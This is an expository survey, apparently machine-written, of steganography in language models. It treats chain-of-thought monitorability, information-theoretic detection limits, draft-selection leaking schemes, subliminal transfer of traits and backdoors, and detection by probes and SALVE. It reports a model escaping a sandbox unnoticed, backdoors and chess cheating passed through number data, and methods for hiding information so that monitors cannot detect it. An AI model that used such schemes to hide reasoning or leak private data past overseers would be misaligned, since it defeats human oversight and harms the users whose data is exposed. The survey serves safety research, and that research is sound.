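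GPT-5 followed 2.6% of the instructions, GPT-5.1 6.0% and GPT-5.2 15.4%. According to Nishimura-Gasparian, OpenAI seemed at least slightly unsure why. Newer Claude models, by contrast, scored lower than some older ones. A comment on *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a post by Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, offers two guesses. More reinforcement learning may have reduced control in the newer models, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have gained control because its training put pressure on its chain of thought.

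The evidence on reinforcement learning conflicts. In the March study, reinforcement learning on maths cut the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, to less than a tenth of what it had been. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase control, as can training on text written by other models. Both results can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Maths training that rewards only correct answers does not reward following instructions about style, but other training may reward following all kinds of instructions.

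Gwern predicted that codes would pass from one model to the next through training data. The finding about model-written text supports a weaker claim, that text from earlier models can evidently change how much control a later model has over its reasoning. Nobody has shown that a later model picked up a code this way.

### Reasoning without writing

OpenAI's November study also measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought. Performance improved as the underlying model became better at predicting text (lower perplexity), and some changes to the architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link with perplexity and points to reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once. Better prediction is a central goal of AI development,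 so developers are unlikely to give it up to keep reasoning visible.

In tests reported in December 2026, UK AISI gave models maths problems to solve without written working, and rated each problem by how long a competition-level maths student would need to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best result for any model tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

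The Institute found that recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, so the result is evidence only about ability.

In another of the Institute's tests, models tried to break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so unnoticed escapes made up

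0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 16%

of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

This sandbox result shows that recent models can choose actions that look harmless. That skill might help with steganography, but it isn't evidence of hidden messages, because choosing such actions doesn't involve any message. The monitor never read the model's reasoning, so the model had no need to disguise it.

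Developers' own measurements are similarly hard to interpret. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The model may have done that part of its reasoning without writing it down, left the information out, or written it in a form the monitor couldn't read. Only the last would be encoded reasoning, and the score doesn't show which explanation is correct. The Institute's figures make the first the most plausible, since models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down.

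A model that is better at unwritten reasoning has less need for steganography, because it doesn't have to hide its working in the text if it can solve the problem without writing. But it may also be more capable of steganography. Karpov's models could hide a message or solve a puzzle, but they could not do both within the computation available for each word. A model that can do more in that computation may be able to combine them. The newest models in Karpov's hidden-reasoning test were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are older than GPT-6 Astra, so their failure may not predict how the current generation would do.

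## Why a hidden message can exist without being detectable

Most tests of trained models relied on a monitor that read the text and judged whether it contained a hidden message. A finding of no message is evidence that the text contained none only if a reader could have detected one, which is a statistical question. Researchers worked out much of the theory for images and network traffic before anyone applied it to language models.

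### Cachin's bound

A monitor can raise a false alarm by accusing an innocent sender, or it can miss a hidden message. It could avoid all false alarms by accusing nobody, or all misses by accusing everybody, but it is hard to keep both error rates low at once.

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a definition of security that limits how well a monitor can detect hidden messages, and he published a fuller version in 2004. The definition uses D, the KL divergence of the cover distribution from the distribution of messages that hide something. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2008) calls a scheme ε-secure if D is smaller than ε, and perfectly secure if D is zero.

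The limit comes from a general rule that Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, applies to detection: processing data can never increase a KL divergence. A monitor reaches its verdict by processing a message, so its verdicts on innocent and coded messages can't diverge by more than the messages do. If α is the rate of false alarms and β the rate of misses, then

α log₂(α ÷ (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α) ÷ β) ≤ D.

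The left side is the KL divergence between the two sets of verdicts. For a monitor that never accuses falsely, α is 0, and the formula simplifies to

β ≥ 2^(−D).

With a divergence of 0.1 bits, β is at least 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.93, so such a monitor misses at least 93% of hidden messages. A careless sender could match this figure exactly by writing perfectly normal messages 93% of the time and messages that no innocent person would ever write the rest of the time, because the monitor would catch only the second kind.

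Tolerating some false alarms does not help much. At the same divergence, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of innocent messages can catch at most about 17% of coded ones. If 1,000 of a million messages are coded, the monitor would catch at most about 170 of them and wrongly flag nearly 50,000 others.

The divergences of independent messages add up, however, so 100 messages with 0.1 bits each have a total divergence of 10 bits. The minimum miss rate for the whole collection then falls to 2^(−10), or about 0.1%.

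A real monitor may do worse than the bound. In the word-count code, any pattern of odd and even word counts could also occur in an innocent letter, so a warden who tolerated no false accusations could never act on word counts. If he accepts even a small fixed rate of false alarms, his chance of missing a coded letter can fall exponentially with the number of coded sentences.

When the divergence is zero, coded messages have exactly the same distribution as innocent ones. Any test of the text then flags both equally often, so the monitor does no better than chance, however much text it collects. The hidden message still exists, because the receiver can read it by combining the text with something the monitor doesn't have, such as a key.

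*Information Forensics and Security* (2023) describes one way to reach zero. A compression program turns ordinary material into a short string of random-looking bits. A sender who knows the cover distribution exactly can reverse this to turn an encrypted message, which already looks random, into ordinary material. Language models suit this method unusually well because they give an exact probability for every token.

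The method requires control over the random draw of each token, which software outside the model normally makes. It is therefore more concerning when someone has tampered with that software, or when an agent can run its own code, than when a model only writes text.

### The square root law

Few senders know the cover distribution exactly. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, 2009) think it unlikely that anyone will ever build a perfectly secure scheme for covers as complex as digital photographs. A sender who imitates innocent messages imperfectly leaves a little evidence each time, so under the square root law the amount they can safely hide grows only with the square root of the text's length.

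In the word-count code, innocent sentences have an odd number of words half the time, and the prisoners' coded sentences do three quarters of the time. If the prisoners code 100 of 10,000 sentences, they add about 25 odd-length sentences to the total. But the number of odd-length sentences in 10,000 innocent ones typically varies by about 50 in either direction, so an extra 25 are too few to stand out from ordinary variation.

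If they keep coding 1% of their sentences until they have written a million, the excess grows to 2,500. Ordinary variation grows only to about 500, because it increases with the square root of the number of sentences, so a warden who counts will almost certainly notice the code.

In this example, the total divergence is about 0.18 × m² ÷ n bits, where m is the number of coded sentences and n the number of sentences altogether:

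| Sentences | Coded sentences | Total divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.18 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.18 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 18 bits |

If the prisoners write a hundred times as much text, they can code only ten times as many sentences without raising their risk of detection. Ker's version of the theorem covers a similar case, with independent bits instead of sentences. A detector can eventually become as accurate as anyone likes if the hidden message grows faster than the square root of n, but every detector eventually becomes nearly useless if the message grows more slowly.

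The top and bottom rows of the table have the same divergence per sentence, 0.000018 bits, so judging a scheme by its average divergence is misleading. More generally, Wang and Moulin note that the average can shrink towards zero while the total grows without limit.

Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, applied four detection methods to three genuine schemes for hiding data in digital images. Across messages and images of various sizes, the results closely matched the law. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that a cover four times as large can hold twice as many hidden bits at the same risk of detection, but the law doesn't specify how many bits the smaller cover can hold.

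The proofs also rest on assumptions. Filler, Ker and Fridrich assume that each element of the cover depends on earlier ones in a simple, unchanging way, and that the sender's changes are independent of one another. Ker showed that the key must grow at least in proportion to the message, since otherwise a warden can search the few places where the message might be. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt", because in some models the amount that can be hidden safely grows in direct proportion to the length of the cover. The models differ in what they assume a realistic sender can do.

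Ker later described the law as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect schemes, in *The square root law of steganography* (2017). It would apply to a model that hides messages in imitations of human emails, because the model can never match real emails perfectly. But a program that samples from a language model and uses the model's own text as the cover has access to the exact distribution of that text. The law would not apply, and the amount the program can hide grows in proportion to the amount it writes.

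### Monitors with limited computing power

Cachin's definition counts every difference between innocent and coded messages, including differences that no monitor could find in practice. For example, suppose a 128-bit key determines which of two readings each of 1,000 sentences has, and the warden knows what message to expect. An innocent letter would almost never yield that message under any key, so the divergence is large. But trying all of the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ keys, at a trillion a second, would take about ten billion billion years.

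*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) proposed a definition that leaves out such differences. In its game, the warden may look at as many innocent messages as he likes. He then chooses secrets for the sender to hide, receives either messages that hide them or innocent messages of the same length, and guesses which he received.

The warden's advantage is how much more often he answers "hidden" when the messages hide something than when they don't. If he answers "hidden" 51% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second, his advantage is 0.01. A scheme is secure if no warden with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

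Hopper and colleagues proved that secure steganographic schemes exist if one-way functions do. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and cryptographers widely believe they exist. In the scheme Hopper's team analysed, the sender draws innocent messages until one encodes the right bit under the shared key. Every message the warden sees therefore comes from the innocent source, and only the sender's choice among them carries information. Ker notes that this takes a lot of work for a very small message. One bit takes about two draws on average, but putting 20 bits into a single message would take about a million.

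Secure steganography is possible when one-way functions exist and the sender can produce varied innocent messages on demand. The messages must vary because the sender hides information by choosing among them. Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed in the 2009 journal version of *Provably Secure Steganography* that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

To avoid detection, a sender has to imitate a whole correspondence, not just each message in it. Computers number the data packets they send one another, and each number is one higher than the last. A packet with an odd number is normal, but a warden would soon become suspicious of a computer that sent only odd-numbered packets.

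The proof assumes that the warden knows the cover distribution, the hiding method and everything the sender has written so far, and lacks only the key. It also assumes that the sender has a perfect source of innocent messages, an assumption Hopper and colleagues called the weakest point of their schemes. A person who writes several letters from the same starting point remembers the earlier ones, so the drafts aren't independent, and a real warden could exploit that. Software can restart a language model from the same point any number of times, so a model comes much closer to the ideal source than a person does.

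The difference between limited and unlimited wardens matters most when the correspondents share no secret. Von Ahn and Hopper (2004) proved in *Public-Key Steganography* that such correspondents can still exchange hidden messages that a computationally limited warden can't detect, although this is impossible against a warden with unlimited computing power. According to *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026), Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2026) have since proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that AI agents can hold undetectable conversations without agreeing on a key beforehand, even when an auditor knows their private contexts.

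### Two senders that look identical

A monitor with ample computing power can fail even when the hidden message uses no key. Pandey and colleagues consider an assistant on a user's device that can read private records and passes routine jobs to another agent in the cloud. Someone might tamper with the assistant so that it reveals a private fact, such as a diagnosis, during a routine job. A monitor reads every message between the two agents.

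This monitor is assumed to know how an approved assistant would write, how often each kind of record occurs, how the cloud agent responds, which attacks to suspect, and the exact distribution of the messages that the assistant sends. It lacks only a trusted record of the private facts behind each message, because providing that record would disclose them.

Their simplest example has two assistants that read fault reports and send each one along one of 16 routes. Each report also contains a private bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, that has nothing to do with the route. Every message states the route and includes one extra bit. The approved assistant picks the extra bit at random, while the leaking assistant copies the private bit into it.

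Both assistants route every report correctly and, on every route, add a 0 half the time and a 1 the other half. All the visible behaviour, including what the cloud agent does next, has the same distribution. But the approved assistant's messages reveal only the route, which is 4 bits about each report, while the leaking assistant's messages reveal 5 bits. Knowing the correct route doesn't help the monitor distinguish the two assistants, and neither does more data, because the distributions are identical.

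An auditor who could see the private bits could identify the assistant correctly three times in four from a single message and the bit behind it. A mismatch proves that the assistant is the approved one, and a match makes the leaking one more likely. Ten matches in a row would be very strong evidence of the leaking assistant, since the approved one would produce such a run only once in 1,024 attempts.

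Pandey and colleagues prove that the example is typical. The distribution of messages is usually consistent with a range of leaks, from nothing beyond what the task requires up to a maximum that depends on how much the messages vary and how much there is to hide. The distribution determines how much is leaked only if, for each route, either the route determines everything private or the approved sender has exactly one possible message.

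The hunger example has the same structure, since a hidden fact decided between two phrases without changing how often each was used overall. In that example, the training software could compare two models in the same context. After training, a developer that runs a model can make a similar comparison by giving it the same prompt with only the private fact changed. This limit on detection therefore applies more to monitors that check messages between two organisations than to a developer that inspects its own system.

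Repetition also makes some leaks detectable. A diagnosis doesn't change between messages, so an assistant that kept copying it into the extra bit would send the same value every time. A monitor that checked that bit would detect the pattern within a few messages. The assistant could avoid this by leaking the diagnosis once and behaving honestly afterwards.

### An experiment with a small language model

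Ordinary messages have no bit set aside for random choices, so Pandey and colleagues tested a more realistic case using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and 64 invented fault reports. The model had to state the fault and its severity and add a short summary. The private bit depended on administrative details in the report, which the researchers told the model not to mention.

A program around the model collected up to 16 honest drafts of each message. A public rule assigned every possible text a 0 or a 1, and the program sent the first draft whose value matched the private bit. If none matched, it sent one more draft, whatever its value. This is a keyless version of the method that Hopper and colleagues analysed.

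About half of all drafts match by chance, so k drafts and a spare should all fail to match with probability (½)^(k+1). With one draft and a spare, the expected success rate is 75%, and the observed rate was 74.4%. With 16 drafts, a reader who applied the public rule recovered the private bit in all 8,192 trials. 98.6% of reports were still routed correctly, compared with 98.9% for the honest model.

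The researchers tried several monitors on these messages. They measured each with a score called AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random coded message as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested a more careful sender, which preserves the distribution of messages:

| Monitor | Sender that selects drafts | Sender that preserves the distribution |
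|---|---|---|
| Checks format and length, one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Checks patterns of characters, one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Checks how improbable the text is, one message | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Knows the selection rule, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the selection rule, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the true private bits, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

General-purpose monitors failed against both senders. The monitor given the selection rule did better against the first sender, even though the honest model had written all of that sender's messages. That monitor's success depended on a flaw in the honest model, which, contrary to its instructions, mentioned at least one administrative detail in 18.8% of messages.

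Such a detail carries some information about the private bit. In honest messages, the detail agrees about half the time with the value that the public rule assigns to the text. The selecting program discards the drafts where the two disagree, so it sends almost none of them. A monitor that knows the rule can notice that they are missing.

If a message reveals nothing about the private bit, selection leaves no such trace. Pandey and colleagues prove that, when both values of the bit are equally likely, the change in the distribution is proportional to how much the honest messages reveal about it. Leaking is therefore harder to detect when the honest model's messages reveal less. They calculated from the honest messages alone that no monitor of single messages could score above 0.671, so the observed 0.645 was close to the limit.

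Detection was harder than the score of 0.972 suggests. At a threshold set in advance, the monitor caught 56% of the coded collections and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the honest ones. There were only 64 collections of each kind, so that 1.6% is a single false alarm. The monitor also had the model's exact tokens and its probabilities for all 64 reports, which is more than a real outside monitor would have.

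The more careful sender drew its drafts from randomly chosen reports with the same route, so the details it mentioned no longer depended on the actual report. A reader could still recover the private bit in 97.7% of trials. The monitor that had scored 0.972 now scored 0.540, close to chance, and only the monitor with the true private bits succeeded. This sender must be able to generate messages for other people's records, unless the honest model never sees the private details.

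A shared key can hide a message even from an auditor who knows every private fact except the key. If the sender and receiver share a fresh random bit for each message, and drafts are equally likely to match either value, the auditor sees text with the same distribution as an honest sender's. Pandey and colleagues point to two systems, Meteor and Discop, that already hide messages in language models' text without changing its distribution.

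### What a fixed interface guarantees

Since monitoring had failed, Pandey and colleagues restricted the messages instead by placing a trusted program between the sender and the receiver. The program worked out the route from each message and passed on only a standard phrase for that route, or "REJECT" if it found no valid route. The receiver needed nothing else, so its decisions stayed the same in all 57,344 comparisons.

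Any fixed format limits how much information a message can carry, and this one limits it to log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. The limit alone isn't much reassurance, because a sender could use those bits for private facts instead of the route.

The stronger guarantee comes from the task. When the sender states the right route, the receiver gets the same phrase that any correct message would have produced, and it contains nothing about the private bit. Only a routing error can carry private information. For a private bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, Pandey and colleagues prove that the leak per message is at most twice the error rate. The selecting sender misrouted 115 of 8,192 reports, so the limit is

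2 × 115 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.028 bits.

After this change, the public rule recovered the private bit 49.95% of the time, which is no better than chance. No other way of reading those messages could have recovered it more than 51.4% of the time. This limit applies to any sender with the same error rate, even one that shares a key with the receiver. A sender can exceed the limit only by making more errors, and anyone who checks whether reports reach the right place can count those errors.

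*Principles of Modern Steganography and Steganalysis* gives the digits of π as an example of a cover that can't hide anything, because a warden can check every digit. A correct routing message leaves the sender just as little choice about what to write.

The limit of 0.028 bits applies to a single message. About 36 messages that each leaked that much about the same diagnosis could be enough to reveal it. The guarantee also doesn't cover receivers that need free text, including any model that has to read its own chain of thought.

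### Why a model's reasoning has no known cover distribution

All these results assume that somebody knows what innocent messages look like. Cachin's divergence compares coded messages with a given cover distribution. Hopper and colleagues let the warden sample innocent messages without limit, and Pandey and colleagues give their monitor the exact behaviour of an approved sender. This assumption is useful for showing that detection is impossible, because a monitor that fails with this much knowledge will also fail with less, but a monitor that succeeds with it may fail without it.

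Researchers who study images have long worried about this assumption. Ker distinguishes artificial covers, which are mathematical objects with a known distribution, from empirical covers such as photographs, which come from the world. Statistical models of empirical covers are very inaccurate. *An Epistemological Approach to Steganography* (Böhme, 2009) argues that the prisoners' problem has an empirical side, and that defining it away greatly oversimplifies the problem.

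A monitor needs to know how a language model would write if it were hiding nothing. The model's text resembles an artificial cover, since anyone with the model can compute the probability of every token, but those probabilities describe how the model actually writes. If training has built a code into the model's habits, the probabilities already include it, and comparing the text with them would give a divergence of zero, whatever the text concealed.

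A monitor would need a separate collection of innocent reasoning, but Anwar and colleagues argue that trying to assemble one is circular. Someone must first decide which chains of thought hide nothing, which is what the collection was meant to help determine. Borrowing a collection from another model doesn't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies a good deal between models and training methods. A test based on one model's style might flag another model just for an odd vocabulary like o3's.

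An earlier copy of the same model is the most natural substitute. If the worry is that someone tampered with an agent after its developer approved it, the approved version is the reference that Pandey and colleagues assume. But in the argument that steganography arises by default, ordinary training produces the code. The copy from before that training is a poor reference because, as Ray pointed out, ordinary learning also makes the two models diverge.

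Because they have no reference for comparison, researchers often ask another language model whether a chain of thought looks suspicious or illegible. Anwar and colleagues object that this assumes hidden content will look abnormal. The check can miss hidden messages, since the loan summaries conveyed nationality in what looked like ordinary prose. It can also flag harmless text, since strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

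The lack of an exact distribution for innocent text hinders a monitor more than a sender. A model hiding a message in its reasoning would have no exact distribution to imitate, but the monitor would have none to compare the reasoning against. There may still be a limit on how much the model could hide without being detected. *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (Ker, 2010) found a parallel to the square root law for detectors that know the cover source only imperfectly. Applying that result requires a formal description of what the detector knows, which nobody has yet provided for a model's reasoning. Anwar and colleagues therefore examine what different readers can do with the text, not just the text itself.

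## What better pattern recognition can and cannot decode

A system that recognises patterns better than people do might read codes that people miss. This makes covert communication easier if the system is the intended receiver and riskier if it is the monitor. With enough examples, a good monitor can learn to spot a subtle pattern, but it can't learn to do without a missing key this way, and some signals make sense only to a model with particular weights.

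### Detectors that learn from examples

The search for hidden messages is called steganalysis. Early detectors relied on statistics that designers chose by hand. A learned detector trains on many texts, each labelled by whether it contains a hidden message, until it can tell the two kinds apart. It can combine faint clues that a designer might not think to measure. Neural networks overtook hand-designed statistics for images during the 2010s. For text, Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 60 detection methods based on neural networks in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, and found that those built on pre-trained language models had gradually become dominant.

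Detection still lags behind hiding. According to Yan and colleagues, most methods that generate text with a hidden message can use today's large language models, but most detectors do not yet use them. Learned detectors also need labelled examples, which researchers can produce for a published hiding method but nobody has for a code that a model might develop during training.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed check can miss a code that a model can usually read. The researchers asked three models to hide short messages in ordinary answers. Under one rule, the models had to convert each letter into 0s and 1s but could choose how to put these into the text. The researchers' checking program found no strings of 0s and 1s in Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers, yet Gemini recovered the message from 331 of its own 400 texts.

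Many of these answers carried the digits in the lengths or first letters of their words. After Tailor and colleagues added checks for such patterns, they found messages in 706 of 7,200 texts, 675 of which Gemini had written. The same checks found no matches when 1,500 texts were compared with unrelated messages, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gemini's writer and reader therefore shared conventions that nobody had specified, although both had instructions to use a code.

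Gwern expected larger models to need fewer examples to learn a code, and proposed testing this by building a code into the training of models of different sizes. A model that learns codes quickly would also make a better monitor, but training usually helps a monitor less than it helps a receiver. A receiver that decodes useful messages correctly does better at its task, and training reinforces that success. A monitor may have no information about which texts contain messages or what the messages mean.

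### What a key takes away

No detector can beat Cachin's bound, and when coded text has exactly the same distribution as innocent text, there is no pattern to find. Yan and Murawaki (2026) tested this case in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, with a program that uses a shared key to hide a message in a language model's choice of tokens without changing any token's probability.

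Detectors based on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, were trained to distinguish the coded texts from ordinary ones. They were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Three people who judged an equal mix of coded and ordinary texts were right 47–51% of the time, depending on which model wrote the texts.

The detectors did not fail because the messages were small. With GPT-2, the program hid 5.93 bits per token, so a 128-bit message needed only about

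128 ÷ 5.93 ≈ 22 tokens.

Yan and Murawaki note that statistical classifiers usually outperform people at this task because they can combine many subtle cues, but there were no cues here.

A more capable monitor could still exploit a mistake, such as a reused key or a weak pseudo-random number generator, but it would then be attacking the cryptography or its implementation. A code that grew out of a model's habits, without control over how tokens are randomly sampled, would probably be less perfectly hidden, so better pattern recognition has more chance of finding it.

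### Subliminal learning

Two models with a common origin can share something like a key that nobody chose. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recounts the main experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt (a standing instruction) telling it to love owls, then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They train a "student", another copy of the original model, on the teacher's answers without showing it the owl instruction. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it shows the teacher's preference for owls.

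The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or chains of thought, and misaligned behaviour could pass to the student in the same way. But the preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which was built on a different base model.

#### Why filters and readers missed it

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the experiment, in which a filter discards any answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The filter works perfectly, so the remaining answers contain no mention of owls, but they still carry the teacher's preference for owls because the signal lies in which numbers the teacher chose.

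*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that language models that inspected the data could not infer the preference either. Later work by Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to a small set of places where teachers with different preferences would write different digits. When training skipped those places, the effect disappeared. Nothing in human language connects those digits with owls, so a reader who knows only what words and numbers mean cannot infer the preference from them.

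In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' stated favourite animals without using a teacher model. They trained the models on lists of random numbers but skipped selected numbers, such as those they predicted would push a model away from elephants. The most effective numbers to skip differed between models, and even between versions of a model trained with the same recipe from different random starting points. A monitor therefore can't learn one dictionary of numbers and apply it to every model.

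#### What a shared starting point contributes

Cloud's team gave a mathematical argument that the effect should occur when the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject nudges the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's weights have moved, so the student also picks up some of the teacher's other changes.

Blank and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. As a model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another such list, and adding it to the activations shifts the model's behaviour, for instance towards a love of cats. The researchers calculated one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

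teacher's vector = average activations with the cat instruction − average with a neutral instruction

student's vector = average activations after training − average before training

During training, the student's vector came to point in much the same direction as the teacher's. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made that model express the preference, and undoing the student's change along this vector removed more than half of the effect.

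A vector for loving cats has obvious effects, such as mentions of cats, and accidental effects on unrelated choices, such as which digit comes next. The filter removes only the obvious effects. A student with the same starting weights can reproduce the digits by learning the vector, which also gives it the love of cats. In a different model, the same concept has a different vector with different side effects. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo, another open model, with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written under the same trait.

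The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. The researchers tested sixteen animals on Qwen, and for four, including frogs and giraffes, the steering vector did not change Qwen's preferences. None of these four preferences transferred to a student model.

#### How far the effect extends

Steering vectors don't explain everything that students learn. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the best steering vector they found raised it only to 48.8%.

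Number sequences also passed on a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student trained on number sequences that contained no names or French, yet it answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, numbers passed on a tendency to cheat at chess. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

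The backdoor and chess students, however, were trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each step. These probabilities contain much more information than the text alone, and someone who collects a model's answers from the web would not have them. The letter-counting student was trained only on text, so its result is better evidence that ordinary-looking writing can carry a complex trait.

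Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable channel. It depends on LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depends on context. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's usual system prompt named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

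Hu and colleagues suspect that when a student model doesn't learn the teacher's trait, the training method is often at fault, since the data may still carry the trait. Two Llama models picked up almost none of the teacher's preferences with the standard method. Both acquired them when the researchers either added sixteen meaningless tokens to the system prompt or trained only the part of the model that converts tokens into numbers.

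Subliminal learning doesn't always require models to share a common origin. Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits passed between different models when the training data covered a wide range of subjects. In another method, researchers use a model to pick existing training examples that favour a trait, and those examples affect unrelated models too. Subliminal learning partly supports Gwern's idea that hidden content can spread through training data, but the content seems to spread most reliably between closely related models.

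### Reading the data with the right model

If the signal depends on a model's weights, a monitor with a copy of those weights may be able to read it. SALVE, a method built on this idea by Hu and colleagues, searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to produce the suspicious data.

The true prompt should win this contest. For any candidate prompt, the average prediction error is

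entropy of the teacher's answers + KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the candidate's.

The entropy is the same for every candidate. The divergence is zero for the teacher's actual prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for any other.

No one can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first adjusts a set of numbers, used in place of a written prompt, until the model predicts the data well. It then has the model express those numbers as a prompt in plain language. It builds this prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict the data.

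The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from teacher models prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts using Qwen2.5-7B, the small open model that had written the lists. GPT-5.4-mini searched for the prompt using samples of the data and the scores of its earlier guesses, and it never named the animal in 20 attempts. One of its guesses was "You are a strict numeric puzzle solver". In this test, access to the weights of the model that wrote the lists mattered more than general reading skill.

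SALVE also worked on data from which students had failed to learn, so a developer could use it to check data before training. It was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from a steering vector instead of a prompt, and the researchers tested it only on data deliberately constructed to carry a trait.

Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) had the opposite problem in *Subliminal Steering*. They could recover a hidden steering vector from data, but in early tests their method failed when the preference came from a prompt. Both methods work best when the investigator correctly guesses how the signal got into the data, which would be hard for a code that nobody planned.

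### Reading inside the model

A developer can also examine a model's activations directly with a linear probe, a simple detector that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the probe on cases where they know the answer, then test it on new ones. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations, although this alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

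In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained versions of Llama and Ministral to leak a four-letter secret from the prompt by encoding it in their choice of words. They then used probes to find the altered models.

Any further training shifts a model's probabilities, so they used activations instead of text statistics. They compared probes on the altered models with probes on the originals, because the secret is in the prompt and even an original model may represent it internally. The probes recovered secrets with up to 33% higher accuracy from the altered models.

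Some of the probes were trained to predict the hidden bits, which required knowing the code. At the final layer, they were right 95–100% of the time in most altered models, compared with about 60% in the originals. The final layer largely determines the next word, and that word reveals the bit to anyone who knows the code, so the probes may simply have been detecting the message just before the model wrote it.

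Other probes, more relevant to a monitor, were used to predict the secret itself without the code. They also did better on the altered models, though by a smaller margin. This gap remained when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions, a mix that made the altered models more useful and so more likely to be deployed.

Westphal and colleagues also scrambled the bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. Even then, probes of the models' internals that didn't rely on the code distinguished the altered models from the originals, except for a version of Ministral in which training had changed all the weights. The probes that predicted individual bits succeeded in only three of eight cases.

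This approach suits an investigation into tampering better than a search for codes that arise by default. The investigator needs the model's activations, an unaltered version for comparison, and example secrets to train the probe on. If ordinary training had produced the code, the investigator would have no unaltered version and no example secrets. Westphal and colleagues add that future training methods might produce models that evade linear probes.

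### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if hidden messages are rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 hides something, and that a detector catches 95% of those messages but wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. In a million messages, the results would be:

| | Messages | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With hidden content | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 |
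| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106. If each alarm took five minutes to review, checking them all would take about 840 hours. Reviewers might still not recognise the 95 messages, since a person who can't read the code may be unable to tell a real alarm from a false one.

This problem often doesn't show up in laboratory tests because they use equal numbers of coded and innocent texts. There, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. When hidden messages are as rare as in the table, half of its alarms would be real only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent message in 10,500.

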